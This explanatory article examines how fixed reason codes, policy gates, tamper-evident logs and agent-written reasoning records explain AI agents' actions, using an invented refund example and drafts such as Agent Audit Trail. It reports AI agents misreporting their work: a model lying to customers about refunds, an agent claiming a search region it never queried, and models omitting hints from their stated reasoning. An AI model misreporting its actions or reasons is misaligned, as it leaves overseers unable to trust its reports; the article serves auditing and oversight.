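# Fixed reason codes for explaining AI agent actions to non-technical readers

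## What a reason code is, and what it leaves out of an agent's record

A reason code is a short label from a fixed list that gives the reason for an action or a refusal. Lenders use reason codes when they turn down an application, and online platforms use them when they take down a post. The list can be short. Stripe, a payments company, gives instructions in *Create a refund* for software that returns a customer's money. The reason field accepts three values (duplicate, fraudulent and requested_by_customer), and the software may also leave it empty. A code set is the whole list, with its definitions and version number.

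Engineers now propose reason codes for AI agents, where the label has to summarize much more. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over several steps. A chatbot is an agent in this sense if it can look up an order and send money back, but not if it only answers questions. The model cannot move money by itself, so it makes a tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions in advance, describes a tool call as a structured request to run a named function with specific parameters, such as "issue refund" with an order number and an amount. Other software executes the request and returns a result. The execution trace is the ordered record of the whole run, including its inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and errors.

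### A refund in seven events

The table below uses an invented example, an online shop whose agent handles refunds. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of a trace into user query, tool input, tool output, reflection (text in which the model comments on its own progress), error and final response. The middle column uses these terms.

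| Event | Kind | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User query | A customer asks for a $180 refund on a lamp that arrived damaged. |
| 2 | Tool input and output | The agent reads the order: one lamp, $180, delivered. |
| 3 | Tool input and output | The agent reads the refund policy: the limit is $200. |
| 4 | Tool input and output | The agent reads the customer's account: a fraud flag is active. |
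| 5 | Reflection | The agent writes a plan to issue the refund. The plan has no mention of the flag. |
| 6 | Tool input and output | The agent calls the refund tool for $180. The tool returns "succeeded". |
| 7 | Final response | The agent reports to the customer that the refund went through. |

Beside this trace, the shop's dashboard shows one label: REFUND_WITHIN_LIMIT.

The label is true, and a reviewer who checks it against events 1 and 3 will find no error. But it leaves out event 4, which contains what a fraud team would most want to know. The label would be equally true if the customer's account were clean, or if the agent had never opened the account. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, makes this point about a much richer summary, a map of which evidence supports which conclusion. Different runs can share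 the same map, so nobody can reconstruct a run from its map, and a single label leaves out far more than the map does.

A trace records what happened, so event 5, "did not act on the flag", shows up only as a gap in the model's plan. The flag may have had some influence on the model, but less than the limit, or it may have made no difference. The trace is consistent with both explanations. With some models, there would be no plan to read. According to FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, a guide from a finance-industry foundation for open-source software, some providers hide the text in which the model works through a problem, and a company that rents the model cannot log text it never receives.

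Event 7 is only the agent's report. The evidence that money moved is in event 6. The two agree here, but they can differ. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run small businesses, found that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds during a simulated year of trading, according to the business magazine Inc.

Real agents can already make the call in event 6. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, its documentation on connecting agents to its systems, lists creating a refund as an available action and marks it for human confirmation. A person who saw only REFUND_WITHIN_LIMIT would presumably confirm the lamp refund. The closest of the three values on Stripe's own list, requested_by_customer, is also true but even less informative.

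### What "why" can mean

Someone who asks why an agent paid a refund may want to know what caused the payment, what permitted it, or what would justify it. These questions can have different answers, but readers can easily take the reason code REFUND_WITHIN_LIMIT as an answer to all three.

Finding the cause of the refund requires an experiment. An investigator can rerun the agent with the limit set at $150 and everything else unchanged, repeating the run several times because a model's output varies. If the agent still pays $180, the limit did not affect the decision. The label would still be true of the original run, but it would name a factor that did not contribute to the refund. Rerunning the agent without the flag would test whether the flag had any influence. Neither the label nor the trace alone is enough to establish the cause.

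The label covers permission best. *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) observes that people must work out what an agent did, why, and whether it had the right to, from a record that the agent largely produced. The paper proposes a short written code of conduct that uses the same vocabulary as the trace. In one of its examples, a research agent may commit a change to a program only if it has first formed a hypothesis that the change supports, so a reviewer can check each commit against the clause that allows it. For the lamp refund, that clause is the $200 limit. But the label doesn't show whether another clause in the policy suspends the limit for flagged accounts. If one does, the refund was forbidden even though it was within the limit.

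Even so, naming the rule is useful, because people can challenge a rule only once they know which rule it is. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent thousands of debt notices to people it had classed as overpaid on benefits. A class action revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied.

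Justification is about whether the refund was a good decision, all things considered. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of how people explain things to one another, separates justification from cause. In this usage, a justification gives the merits of a decision and need not describe how anyone reached it. Legal writers tend to tie the two together. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as the main factors behind a decision, and a justification as that explanation plus why the decision was right and just. Miller's usage suits agents better because a good defence of an action may bear no relation to what produced it. If the fraud flag was a clerical mistake and the lamp really did arrive in pieces, the refund was justified, even though nothing in the trace shows that the agent had established either fact.

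A reason can also explain an action without counting in favour of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but nothing counts in favour of killing her, since she is faithful. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in software, where a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

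The encyclopedia entry also shows that reasons can count for or against an action. A joke being funny is a reason to tell it, but the embarrassment it will cause someone is a reason not to, and the verdict depends on both. The lamp label, REFUND_WITHIN_LIMIT, gives only a reason for the refund. It leaves out the flag, which was a reason against, because the record has room for only one favourable reason. Whoever designs the whole code set would need to decide whether to add a code for warnings that the agent read and passed over.

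*The Case Against Explainability* also notes, following the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, that a reason is normally broader than the decision it supports. "Within the limit" covers the refund for this lamp, but also every other refund under $200 to any customer, including those with flagged accounts. Few shops would accept that as a general rule. An auditor can learn something from a code just by asking whether the company would accept the same reason in the next hundred cases it covers.

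### Four ways to assign a code

How much REFUND_WITHIN_LIMIT is worth as evidence depends on what put it there.

1. A rule emits it. A policy gate, which is software outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates a proposed action by applying written rules, compares $180 with $200 and issues the label along with its approval. The label then records a check that actually ran. It is good evidence about permission, as far as the rule goes.
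2. A calculation derives it from a model's score. Some lenders score applicants with a statistical model, divide the score among its inputs (an attribution), and turn the inputs that did most damage into codes. The refund agent produces no such score, though a scoring model may well have produced the fraud flag.
3. The agent selects it. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents, includes a shop policy under which a customer may cancel an order for one of two reasons, "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake", and no others. A customer who found the lamp cheaper elsewhere has to fit one of them. The instructions to a shop agent in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) go further and make "no longer needed" the default unless the customer specifies something else. In that shop's records, the code may mean only that nobody gave a reason.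 Whether agents report their own reasons accurately is a separate and harder question.
4. A person or a second model assigns it after reading the trace. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, had GPT-4.1 sort 32 failed runs of a programming agent into a fixed list of failure types, and the model chose correctly in 26. Most of the errors came in runs where several things had gone wrong at once, and the system sometimes picked one dominant category for such runs. The lamp trace is a case of this kind, with two facts competing for one label.

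The label looks the same whichever of these produced it, so readers can't tell who assigned it unless the record says so. Stripe's refund field partly solves this problem. According to Stripe's documentation, the merchant supplies duplicate, fraudulent or requested_by_customer, while Stripe's own systems generate a fourth value, expired_uncaptured_charge, so the value shows whether it came from the merchant or Stripe. A code can also trigger an action. A person or agent who enters "fraudulent" as the reason for a refund also adds the customer's card and email address to the merchant's block lists.

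### Who reads codes, and to decide what

Lazar holds that whether an explanation is adequate depends on what its audience is trying to do and what they can follow. By that standard, the lamp label is far more adequate for some readers than for others.

A customer wants to know whether to contest a decision or do something differently next time. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes both uses for reasons in *What goes into an explanation?*. A code can be enough for that. If the agent had refused the refund with a code such as DAMAGE_NOT_SHOWN, the customer would have known to send a photograph. In this case the customer got the $180, so they have nothing to contest and will probably never look at the code.

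The shop's manager decides whether to keep the agent running, and with what limit. Counts of codes are useful for this decision but can mislead. A manager who sees a year of REFUND_WITHIN_LIMIT and no complaints might well raise the limit to $300 without learning how many of those refunds went to flagged accounts.

To establish whether the controls worked, an auditor has to get from the code back to the events behind it. If the code included pointers to events 1 and 3, the auditor could at least find the right trace and see event 4 there. The auditor also needs grounds for trusting the trace. FINOS warns that logs only the operator can produce or vouch for formally count as record-keeping but weaken its purpose, and Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed report traces that would reveal tampering.

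Regulators mostly care about patterns across many decisions. Lazar argues that when each decision matters little to the person concerned but the total matters a great deal, explaining the system as a whole is more urgent than explaining a single case. Standard codes suit this well because a regulator can count them across thousands of decisions and compare firms, provided that the firms use the codes in the same way.

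To decide who is answerable in a particular case, a court needs the sequence of events, what the agent had permission to do, and some assurance that nobody has altered the evidence. FINOS therefore recommends a documented chain of custody for audit records, and technical staff who can testify about them. A reason code can at best help the court find the relevant records.

### Codes against raw logs and free text

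Handing over the raw log gives readers the flag and lets them ask questions that nobody thought of when the agent ran. But the log may be too long to read in full. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* describes a network of agent-run vending machines small enough for staff to watch almost every customer interaction. Even there, staff could not keep up with everything the models wrote, so the company has a second model read it. A log can also leave the agent's reasons unclear. Meng and colleagues call traces "detailed but semantically thin" because a reader can see which tool the agent called and still not know whether it sent an email because the user wanted it to or because it guessed that the user might.

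Free text can explain the lamp refund in one sentence by saying that it was under the limit and that the agent went ahead despite a fraud flag. But nothing requires the writer of the text, whether the agent or another model, to mention the flag. In the user study in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants liked having an explanation beside each step but often found it insufficient. One complained that the agent gave no reason for its choice when several were possible, and three wanted to be able to ask follow-up questions. Free text is also hard to count. A manager can find every refund with a given code in seconds, but ten thousand differently worded paragraphs have to be interpreted before they can be sorted.

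Joshi compared roughly these three formats. Twenty people, ten of them in non-technical jobs, each looked at three failed runs of the programming agent: one as a raw trace, one as a trace with an explanation from a general-purpose chatbot, and one as a structured report built on the fixed list of failure types. The non-technical readers identified the root cause 18% of the time from the raw trace, 52% with the chatbot's explanation and 76% with the structured report. On average, they took 12.8 minutes to understand the failure from the raw trace, 7.1 with the chatbot's explanation and 4.2 with the structured report.

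These differences are large, even for a group of ten, and are a good argument against giving lay readers a bare log. They are weaker evidence for codes, because Joshi did not test the labels alone. The structured report also contained a flow diagram, a written account of the failure and advice on how to fix it, and eighteen of the twenty participants mentioned the diagrams without prompting.

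## Codes issued by a rule that can block the action: the Agent Audit Trail draft

A policy gate can refuse an action as well as label it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents that includes nine codes for such refusals. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

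The draft is a work in progress, and the IETF has not adopted it. Sharif chose the intended status on its cover, "Standards Track". The IETF's page for the first version, which Sharif submitted in March 2026, lists no responsible director and no publication stream, so no part of the organisation had taken it on. In July the IETF declined the request in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) for a session on the wider subject of auditing agents.

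Revision 01 dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. In *No Decision Without a Record*, a November paper on a similar gate, Shaw (2026) writes that the latest revision includes signed statements that a log is complete. Revision 01 has none, so a newer revision probably exists. Sharif had the EU's logging requirements for high-risk AI in mind and says they start in August 2026, but Shaw says an amendment has moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.

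### How a gate decides

*Before the Tool Call* describes a gate as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

The gate takes the proposed tool call T, the agent's identity and permissions P, and the written policy Π, and returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate) and a log entry L. The same inputs must always give the same decision, which rules out a language model inside the gate. Every valid request must get a decision, every decision must produce a signed log entry, and the tool must not run without an "allow". If the policy is unavailable or the agent's credentials have expired, the gate refuses the call.

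Working gates don't always meet these conditions. The ones in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) let a call through if the gate's code crashes, because the designers did not want faults in the gate to block legitimate actions. Oathpost, the gate that Shaw tested, lets an action run by default when the gate gives no answer, and the software on the agent's side records this. With either gate, an action that wasn't refused may not have passed the rules.

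### One refusal, field by field

Suppose the shop from the lamp example puts a gate in front of its refund tool, with a rule against refunds to flagged accounts. The agent asks to refund $180 and the gate refuses. In Sharif's format the gate would write a record with twelve compulsory fields and some optional ones. These are the fields that matter most to a reader:

| Field | Value for the lamp | Meaning |
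|---|---|---|
| Action type | decision | The record is about a choice, not a tool's reply or an error. |
| Outcome | denied | A policy or permission check blocked the action. |
| Record phase | pre_execution | The gate wrote the record before the action could run. |
| Recording component | the gate's address | The gate wrote the record, not the agent. |
| Previous hash | 64 characters | A fingerprint of the record before this one. |
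| Refusal codes | SHOP_FRAUD_FLAG | The shop had to invent this code, since none of the nine fits. |

The outcome field has five possible values: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. "Success" means that the gate approved the action if the gate writes the record beforehand, but that the action worked if it writes the record afterwards. A manager who counts successes could therefore count one payment twice, or count a payment that the gate approved and the bank then rejected. When a firm erases a record under EU privacy law, the placeholder that replaces it also has the outcome "success", even if the original recorded a refusal.

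An agent that keeps its own log can leave things out. Sharif allows agents to keep their own logs if no outside authority has confirmed their identity, and recommends a separate recorder for the rest. The least reliable logs may therefore come from the agents that outsiders know least about.

### When the gate writes the record

Suppose the shop has no gate. The agent pays the $180 at 2 p.m., and at midnight a program compares the day's refunds with the policy and writes "denied" beside this one. The entry is correct about the policy, but the money has already gone. A reader who sees only "denied" can't distinguish this entry from a refusal that stopped the payment. Sharif acknowledges that the first version of the format had this gap. Revision 01 therefore requires the value pre_execution on every decision with the outcome "denied" or "escalated". In high-risk systems, a payment needs a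 record of the authorisation before it happens and a second record of the result afterwards.

This closes the gap only if the field is accurate. A program that checks the log can confirm that the value is present, but not when the gate wrote the record. One record in Sharif's worked example has the value pre_execution but also gives a duration of 145 milliseconds for the completed action, which nobody could have known before the action finished.

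In *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, a rival Internet-Draft, Bradley B (2026) puts more weight on whether the action could have happened without going through the gate. If the refund tool accepts calls only through the gate, a refusal means no payment. If the agent can also call the tool directly, the gate's decisions are only advisory, and the shop may have a refusal on file even though the customer received $180. Approvals are harder because the payment exists and an auditor has to establish that the decision came first. B proposes that the gate issue a single-use value with each approval, which the refund tool must receive before it pays, so that the payment cannot have come before the decision.

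Some companies deliberately run a gate without letting it block actions, for instance to test a new policy. In Oathpost's "observe" setting, the gate records a forbidden call as DENY but lets it run, and a second field shows the effective decision as ALLOW. A count based only on DENY entries will therefore include actions that went ahead.

Shaw also tested whether the records survive breakdowns. Oathpost stores each decision before sending it, and does not send a decision it cannot store. Shaw sent 155,946 requests over 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database or a full disk. Every decision that reached the requester had a matching record. But the log also contained 287 decisions that never arrived and 4,548 that arrived after two seconds, by which time the standard software on the agent's side would have stopped waiting. An "allowed" entry therefore means that the gate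 approved the action, and an auditor needs another source to find out whether it ran. Shaw built both the gate and the test and ran everything on one laptop, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### What the chain of hashes protects

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some content. Changing one character of the content changes the fingerprint. In Sharif's format each record contains the fingerprint of the record before it:

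prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record N−1)))

JCS puts the earlier record into one standard written form, and SHA-256 computes its fingerprint, which is written as 64 hexadecimal characters. If someone later changes the lamp refusal, its fingerprint will no longer match the copy in the following record. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every record after it.

An operator who holds the whole file can do that. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article about an open-source log of the same kind, gives the example of a vendor who deletes the records of an embarrassing day and reseals the chain. Removing the newest records is easier, because no later record refers to them. They can also be lost by accident. Shaw tried a database setting that confirms a decision before saving it to disk. Crashes then erased seven decisions that the requesters had already received, but every chain still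 passed its checks.

The remedy is to keep some record outside the operator's control. *aiAuthZ* (2026), another gate design, provides the latest hash so that the operator can save it in a store that doesn't permit changes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log outside that software flagged all 28. Sharif recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate system but doesn't require it.

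### The nine refusal codes

Sharif's field for refusal codes can hold several codes at once. It is optional, but the draft recommends it for agents whose identity an outside authority has confirmed.

| Code | In plain words | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| SANCTIONS_HIT | The action involves someone on a sanctions list. | Manager |
| CAPABILITY_NOT_GRANTED | The agent lacks permission for this action. | Manager |
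| AGENT_REVOKED | Someone has withdrawn the agent's credentials. | Manager |
| INSUFFICIENT_TRUST_LEVEL | The checks on the agent's identity were too weak for this action. | Engineer |
| ACTION_UNKNOWN | The action is not on the agent's registered list. | Engineer |
| SEQUENCE_VIOLATION | The steps came in the wrong order. | Engineer |
| TIMESTAMP_STALE | The time on the request is outside the accepted window. | Engineer |
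| REPLAY_DETECTED | The request looks like a copy of one already carried out. | Engineer |
| NONCE_REUSED | The request contains a one-time number that an earlier request had used. | Engineer |

The last column is a judgement about who could do something useful with the code alone. SANCTIONS_HIT is the easiest case, since a manager will know to hold the payment and call the compliance team. But the format records only whether the screening came back clear, matched or failed, and which version of the list the provider used. The compliance team has to look elsewhere to learn whether the match is real or a namesake.

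A manager can do very little with NONCE_REUSED. It may mean that an attacker resent an old request, or that the shop's own software tried again after losing its connection. Only someone who can read the technical logs can tell which. REPLAY_DETECTED has much the same meaning, and the draft has no rule for choosing between the two, so two firms could record the same event differently. SEQUENCE_VIOLATION is a borderline case. If the step out of order was a manager's approval, the manager needs to know, but the code doesn't name the step.

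Most of the list is about security, and an ordinary business refusal has no obvious place in it. *APort Vault* (2026) tested AI agents that make payments through a gate. At three of its levels, the gate refused 187 payment calls: 148 because the recipient was not on the approved list, 17 for an invalid amount, 13 for breaking a limit and 9 for a missing audit code. None of the nine codes names any of these reasons, although a firm could stretch CAPABILITY_NOT_GRANTED to cover some of them. The 187 calls came from 172 test runs, and 15 of those runs also included a successful payment, so money can still leave the account in a run that has a refusal code.

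Firms can add their own codes, and Sharif suggests giving these a prefix, as in ACME_LIMIT_EXCEEDED. This makes the format usable for refunds but makes it harder to compare firms. A regulator who wanted to count refusals caused by spending limits would first have to work out which codes each firm uses for them. The draft requests public registers to standardize the words for action types and outcomes, but it doesn't request one for refusal codes. Other projects already use quite different names. Codes in *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' access to tools, include agent.auto_execute_expired and agent.preflight_required, and neither has a clear equivalent among Sharif's nine.

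### What the draft records about an approval

The refusal codes apply only when the outcome is "denied". In the original lamp example the refund went through, so REFUND_WITHIN_LIMIT could not be one of them. The shop could add the label in a field of its own, but no other firm would know what it meant. Sharif also requires a reason when an agent hands a case to a person, such as policy_requires_human, but there is no fixed list of those reasons either.

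The draft logs approvals in a "decision" record. Sharif's worked example follows a payment agent through a £500 transfer that takes about 1.2 seconds and produces six records. The fourth is the approval, which includes a confidence of 0.97, a risk score of 0.12, the number of alternatives considered (two), a reference to "payment-policy-v3.2" and a hash of the agent's reasoning.

The policy reference is the closest thing here to a reason code, but it names a whole policy, so a reader can't tell whether the £500 passed because it was under a limit or because no clause applied to it. The draft has no method for calculating confidence, so 0.97 from one agent may not mean the same as 0.97 from another. The record doesn't name the two alternatives, and nobody can read the reasoning in it because the format bans raw inputs and outputs to protect privacy. If the company has kept a copy of the reasoning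 elsewhere, the hash can confirm that nobody has altered it.

The sequence of records is more informative than the approval itself. The sanctions check, run against that day's list, came back clear 15 milliseconds before the approval, and the payment record refers to the approval that authorised it. An auditor who trusts the log can establish that the check came first, but a non-technical reader would need someone to explain the records.

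### Lumyn's refund codes

Lumyn, an open-source gate, has a list of reason codes written partly for refunds. Its documentation illustrates a design but isn't evidence that the design works. According to Lumyn's *Reason Codes Are A Contract*, a code keeps its meaning within each version of the list, and figures that change from case to case go in separate fields. For example, the gate uses the code CHARGEBACK_RISK_BLOCK when it blocks a refund because of the risk of a chargeback, in which the customer's bank takes the payment back. The estimated probability, such as 0.87, goes in its own field. If the code were CHARGEBACK_RISK_87_PERCENT, a case at 92% would need a new code, and the two cases would be counted separately.

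A code can keep the same name while the rule behind it changes. In an example record from Lumyn, an agent asks to refund $201 and the gate passes the case to a person with the code REFUND_OVER_ESCALATION_LIMIT. The record contains the amount, the rule number and a hash of the policy, but not the limit. Elsewhere in the documentation, the same code belongs to a rule with a limit of $250, which the $201 refund would not have triggered. So if this code appears half as often in March as in February, customers may be asking for less money, or someone may have raised the limit. The policy hash would reveal the change, but only if a reader compared the two months.

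Lumyn returns every code that applies. For example, one refused $500 refund has both CHARGEBACK_RISK_BLOCK and REFUND_OVER_ESCALATION_LIMIT. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* check their rules in order and give only the reason from the first rule that blocks the action. A single reason is easier to read, but a customer who fixes that problem may then be refused for another. The number of times each reason is recorded also depends on the order of the rules.

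Approvals also get codes. In Lumyn's *What is a Decision Record?*, a $50 refund has the code REFUND_SMALL_LOW_RISK, which is far more informative to a manager than a reference to version 3.2 of a policy. Other codes on the list are less helpful. For example, FAILURE_MEMORY_SIMILAR_BLOCK means that the request resembled an earlier one that turned out badly, which a customer can probably do little about.

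### Running a decision again

Because a gate contains no language model, a reviewer can repeat its decision exactly. Lumyn's *Replay guarantees* promises that the same stored record and software version will produce the same verdict and codes. The record must include any information the gate fetched from outside.

This makes the cause of a refusal much easier to establish than the cause of an agent's own choices, which vary from run to run. An investigator can change the refund amount from $500 to $200 and run the gate once to see whether the refund passes. If the chargeback risk alone is enough to block it, the gate will refuse again, and the customer will learn that asking for less would not have helped.

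Replay does not test whether the inputs were true. With Lumyn, the company's own software supplies the evidence, such as a "low" risk entry for the customer's card. If the fraud flag on the lamp customer's account was a clerical mistake, every replay will return the same refusal with the same code.

### Whether a precise code helps someone probe the rules

A precise code that helps an honest customer or agent correct a request can also help a dishonest one adjust the next attempt. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, list detailed feedback as something an attacker could exploit. They suggest limiting the rate of requests, giving the model only a general message, and controlling access to the audit record separately.

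A code for an exceeded limit reveals that a limit exists, but a figure beside it would also reveal what the limit is. Keeping figures in separate fields, as Lumyn does, lets a company release the code and withhold the figure. Someone who can make many attempts may still find the limit by seeing which ones are blocked, so withholding the figure is a weak defence unless the company also restricts the number of attempts.

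Vague wording also has a drawback. At another level of *APort Vault*, the gate refused every payment call, and 4,960 test runs produced 9,385 refusals, so the models often tried again. An agent that gets no reason can only guess what to change. It seems sensible to store the precise code every time and decide separately how much of it to show each reader.

### What a gate's code leaves out about the agent

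A gate's code identifies the rule that fired. SHOP_FRAUD_FLAG would explain why the lamp refund stopped, but not why the agent asked for the refund after reading the flag. This matters to the shop because an agent that ignores warnings will also ignore them where no rule can block it. A manager who sees more refusals this month could conclude that the gate is working well, even though the agent has got worse.

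A request can include the agent's purpose. Lumyn's $201 record has an intent field containing "Refund duplicate charge for order 82731", but the code doesn't depend on it. In Zhu and Wang's design, the agent states its purpose, the expected effect and the risk in fixed categories, and the gate compares these statements with data in the company's own systems. The gate let through none of the 96 test cases that Zhu and Wang wrote to contain a serious contradiction. This kind of check can show that the stated purpose fits what the customer asked for, but not that the purpose led the agent to make the request.

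## Reasons written by the agent itself: the Agent Execution Record

A gate's code can't show why the agent asked for a refund. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) of Oracle's cloud computing division propose that the agent write down its reasons in fixed fields as it works. They call the result an Agent Execution Record.

Vispute and Kadam have in mind agents that investigate hundreds of technical faults a day with nobody watching. The team in charge might ask how often the agent changes its plan after the first step, or what kind of evidence tends to come before a wrong diagnosis. An ordinary trace may contain the answers, but only in the model's own wording, which varies from run to run and is hard to count.

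### A database failure in four steps

The paper's example is a ticket numbered DBINFRA-1458, which reports that programs can't connect to a database running on three machines. The agent starts with a four-part plan: look up the database's network address, check the listeners (the programs on each machine that accept connections), check the network, and review recent changes. At each step it fills in three fields. The intent is why it chose the action, the observation is what it concluded from the result, and the inference is how that conclusion affects what it does next. In plain words, the first two steps look like this:

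| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Look up the database's name, to rule out a network cause | Check the listener on every machine, to find the one that is failing |
| Tool result | The name leads to three addresses | Machines 1 and 2 are fine; machine 3 has no listener |
| Observation | The lookup works and all three addresses are responding | The missing listener explains the failed connections |
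| Inference | Rule out the lookup and go on to the listeners | This is the immediate cause but not the root cause, so make a new plan |

After step 2 the agent revises its plan. The record keeps version 1 and adds version 2, which deals only with machine 3. It also includes the reason for the change and a pointer to the step that triggered it. Two steps later the agent concludes that machine 3 ran out of memory. Its verdict cites steps 2, 3 and 4 as evidence and lists two explanations it rejected, each with the step that ruled it out.

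A reviewer can learn far more from this record than from a single label. In the lamp refund, an agent keeping such a record would have to write an observation after reading the customer's account. If it wrote "account is active", a reviewer could compare that with the tool's result and see that the agent had left out the fraud flag.

The three fields, however, contain free-text sentences rather than reason codes. The short names in the plan, such as check_dns, are closer to reason codes. The design also lets a company add its own vocabulary, such as a fixed list of root causes, so a shop could add a list of refund reasons.

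The example contains a mistake that Vispute and Kadam don't mention. The verdict rules out a break in the network because step 1 supposedly found every machine reachable. But step 1 was a name lookup, which returns addresses without contacting the machines. The agent's first plan included a network check, but the agent dropped that plan before running the check. The conclusion may still be right, and step 2, which got normal results from two of the machines, would have been better evidence for it. But a reader who knows nothing about networks couldn't tell that the stated reason doesn't match the step it cites.

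### Identical tool calls, different intents

Vispute and Kadam argue against inferring the agent's reasons from the log afterwards, using two imagined runs of the same investigation. In run A, the agent checks the listeners because it is working through the system layer by layer. In run B, it checks them because it noticed the letters "TNS" in the error message. The tool calls and their results are identical, so a reader can't tell from the log which intent the agent had.

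They also put the argument in general terms. The stored state of a run at step k is

S_k = (M_k, C_k, T_k)

where M is the messages so far, C is the internal values of the agent's software and T is the tool calls with their results. The reasoning at the same step is

R_k = (I_k, O_k, N_k, P_k)

which stands for intent, observation, inference and the version of the plan. Their claim is that nobody can, in general, reliably recover R from S in a form that allows comparison across runs. They don't claim that recovery is always impossible, since the messages may include a reason. But the agent may not have given one, may have made one up after the fact, or may word the same reason differently each time.

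The argument shows that a list of tool calls isn't enough to establish an agent's intent, but adding an intent field may not be enough either. The agent in run B could write that it was checking each layer in turn even if that wasn't its reason, perhaps because models often describe troubleshooting that way. The two records would then be identical, including the intent field.

Recording the intent early prevents one kind of rationalisation. If the agent writes its intent before step 2, it can't adjust it to fit the result of step 2 or the later discovery about memory. But the design doesn't seem to guarantee this order. Vispute and Kadam's software logs each step with a single command, and each entry contains both the intent and the tool's result, so the agent may already know the result when it writes the intent. An auditor would want a separate time stamp for the intent.

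Rerunning the agent with "TNS" removed from the error message could help tell run A from run B. Vispute and Kadam describe a "mock replay" that repeats an investigation using stored tool results instead of live systems. They propose it for comparing models and prompts, but it would also make this test easy to run.

Vispute and Kadam concede four risks with self-reported reasons:

- The agent may construct a coherent story that doesn't reflect how it decided.
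- It may fill the fields with plausible text that has no real content.
- Different families of models explain themselves in different styles, which makes their records hard to compare.
- A prompt that demands reasons may produce more words without more insight.

They defend the record by pointing out that doctors' case notes and judges' opinions are also self-reported, and that both professions rely on them for audit. This is a fair point about usefulness. But a hospital can question a doctor about a note and hold the doctor responsible for it, whereas an agent's reply to a later question is more generated text with the same weaknesses.

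### Checking the account against independent logs

Vispute and Kadam have a stronger answer for the part of the record that describes actions. Three programs outside the agent's control keep their own logs. One sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and response. Another records the commands the agent runs on its computer, and the third records which files the agent creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these logs but can't alter them.

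After the session, a program called the reconciler compares the logs with the agent's account to find calls the agent omitted, which appear only in the logs, and calls it fabricated, which appear only in the account. For calls that appear in both, the reconciler checks that the tool's name and inputs match.

Vispute and Kadam give an example from their own deployment. An agent reported that it had searched the Montreal region, but it had requested Ashburn in its tool call. An engineer who trusted the report would have ruled out Montreal even though the agent had never looked there. The reconciler can catch this by comparing the reported region with the requested one, without knowing anything about the agent's reasoning.

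The reconciler then adds a fidelity score between 0 and 1 to the record. The score combines the share of tool calls and commands that the account covers, the share of tool names that match, and the rates of fabricated and hidden calls. The paper has no formula for combining these figures and lists no separate component for wrong inputs, so it is unclear how much the Montreal error would lower the score. If the score were simply the share of matching calls, one wrong region in 50 calls would give 0.98, which a manager would probably consider excellent even if the whole diagnosis depended on that call. A manager would learn more from a list of the mismatches.

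The score can't check the intent, observation or inference. It can confirm that an agent that wrote "rule out DNS" ran a name lookup, but not that it ran the lookup for that purpose. The mistaken claim about step 1 of DBINFRA-1458 wouldn't lower the score either, because the lookup ran as recorded. A refund agent could score a perfect 1 by recording all its calls correctly, even if it ignored the fraud flag and gave REFUND_WITHIN_LIMIT as its reason.

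Vispute and Kadam's design is reasonable, but they publish no fidelity scores, even from their own deployment, so there is no evidence yet of how accurate the stated intents are. They plan to have experts rate the stated intents of 50 steps, to test whether experts agree more often with verdicts in which the agent was more confident, and to replay 50 incidents with a different prompt. The only figures so far are rough storage estimates for an invented ten-step investigation. The new record would take 25 to 130 kilobytes, against about 560 for the usual snapshots of an agent's state.

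Chang and Chang (2026) propose a stricter rival design in *TRACE*, whose records are not execution traces. The agent may not save a memory or go ahead with a plan until a record exists that contains the claim behind it, the kind of reasoning the claim needs, the evidence, any tests, what is missing, and a verdict. In their example, a model predicts that a flood rescue plan will succeed, but the model's reliability scores are poor. The verdict is therefore to hold the plan and request a drone observation, which leads to a different route. The recorded reasons would thus affect whether the agent acts, as a gate's rules do. But Chang and Chang made up the example, report no performance results, and leave testing to future work. They also state that TRACE's scores measure compliance with its own policy, not the quality of the reasoning.

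### Experiments on whether stated reasons are accurate

Neither design comes with data on faithfulness, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Researchers often test faithfulness by giving a model the same question with and without a hint that favours one answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to the summary of their results in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), models disclosed using a hint in well under 20% of cases. Training that rewarded good outcomes made the models disclose hints more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. The models were older and not working as agents.

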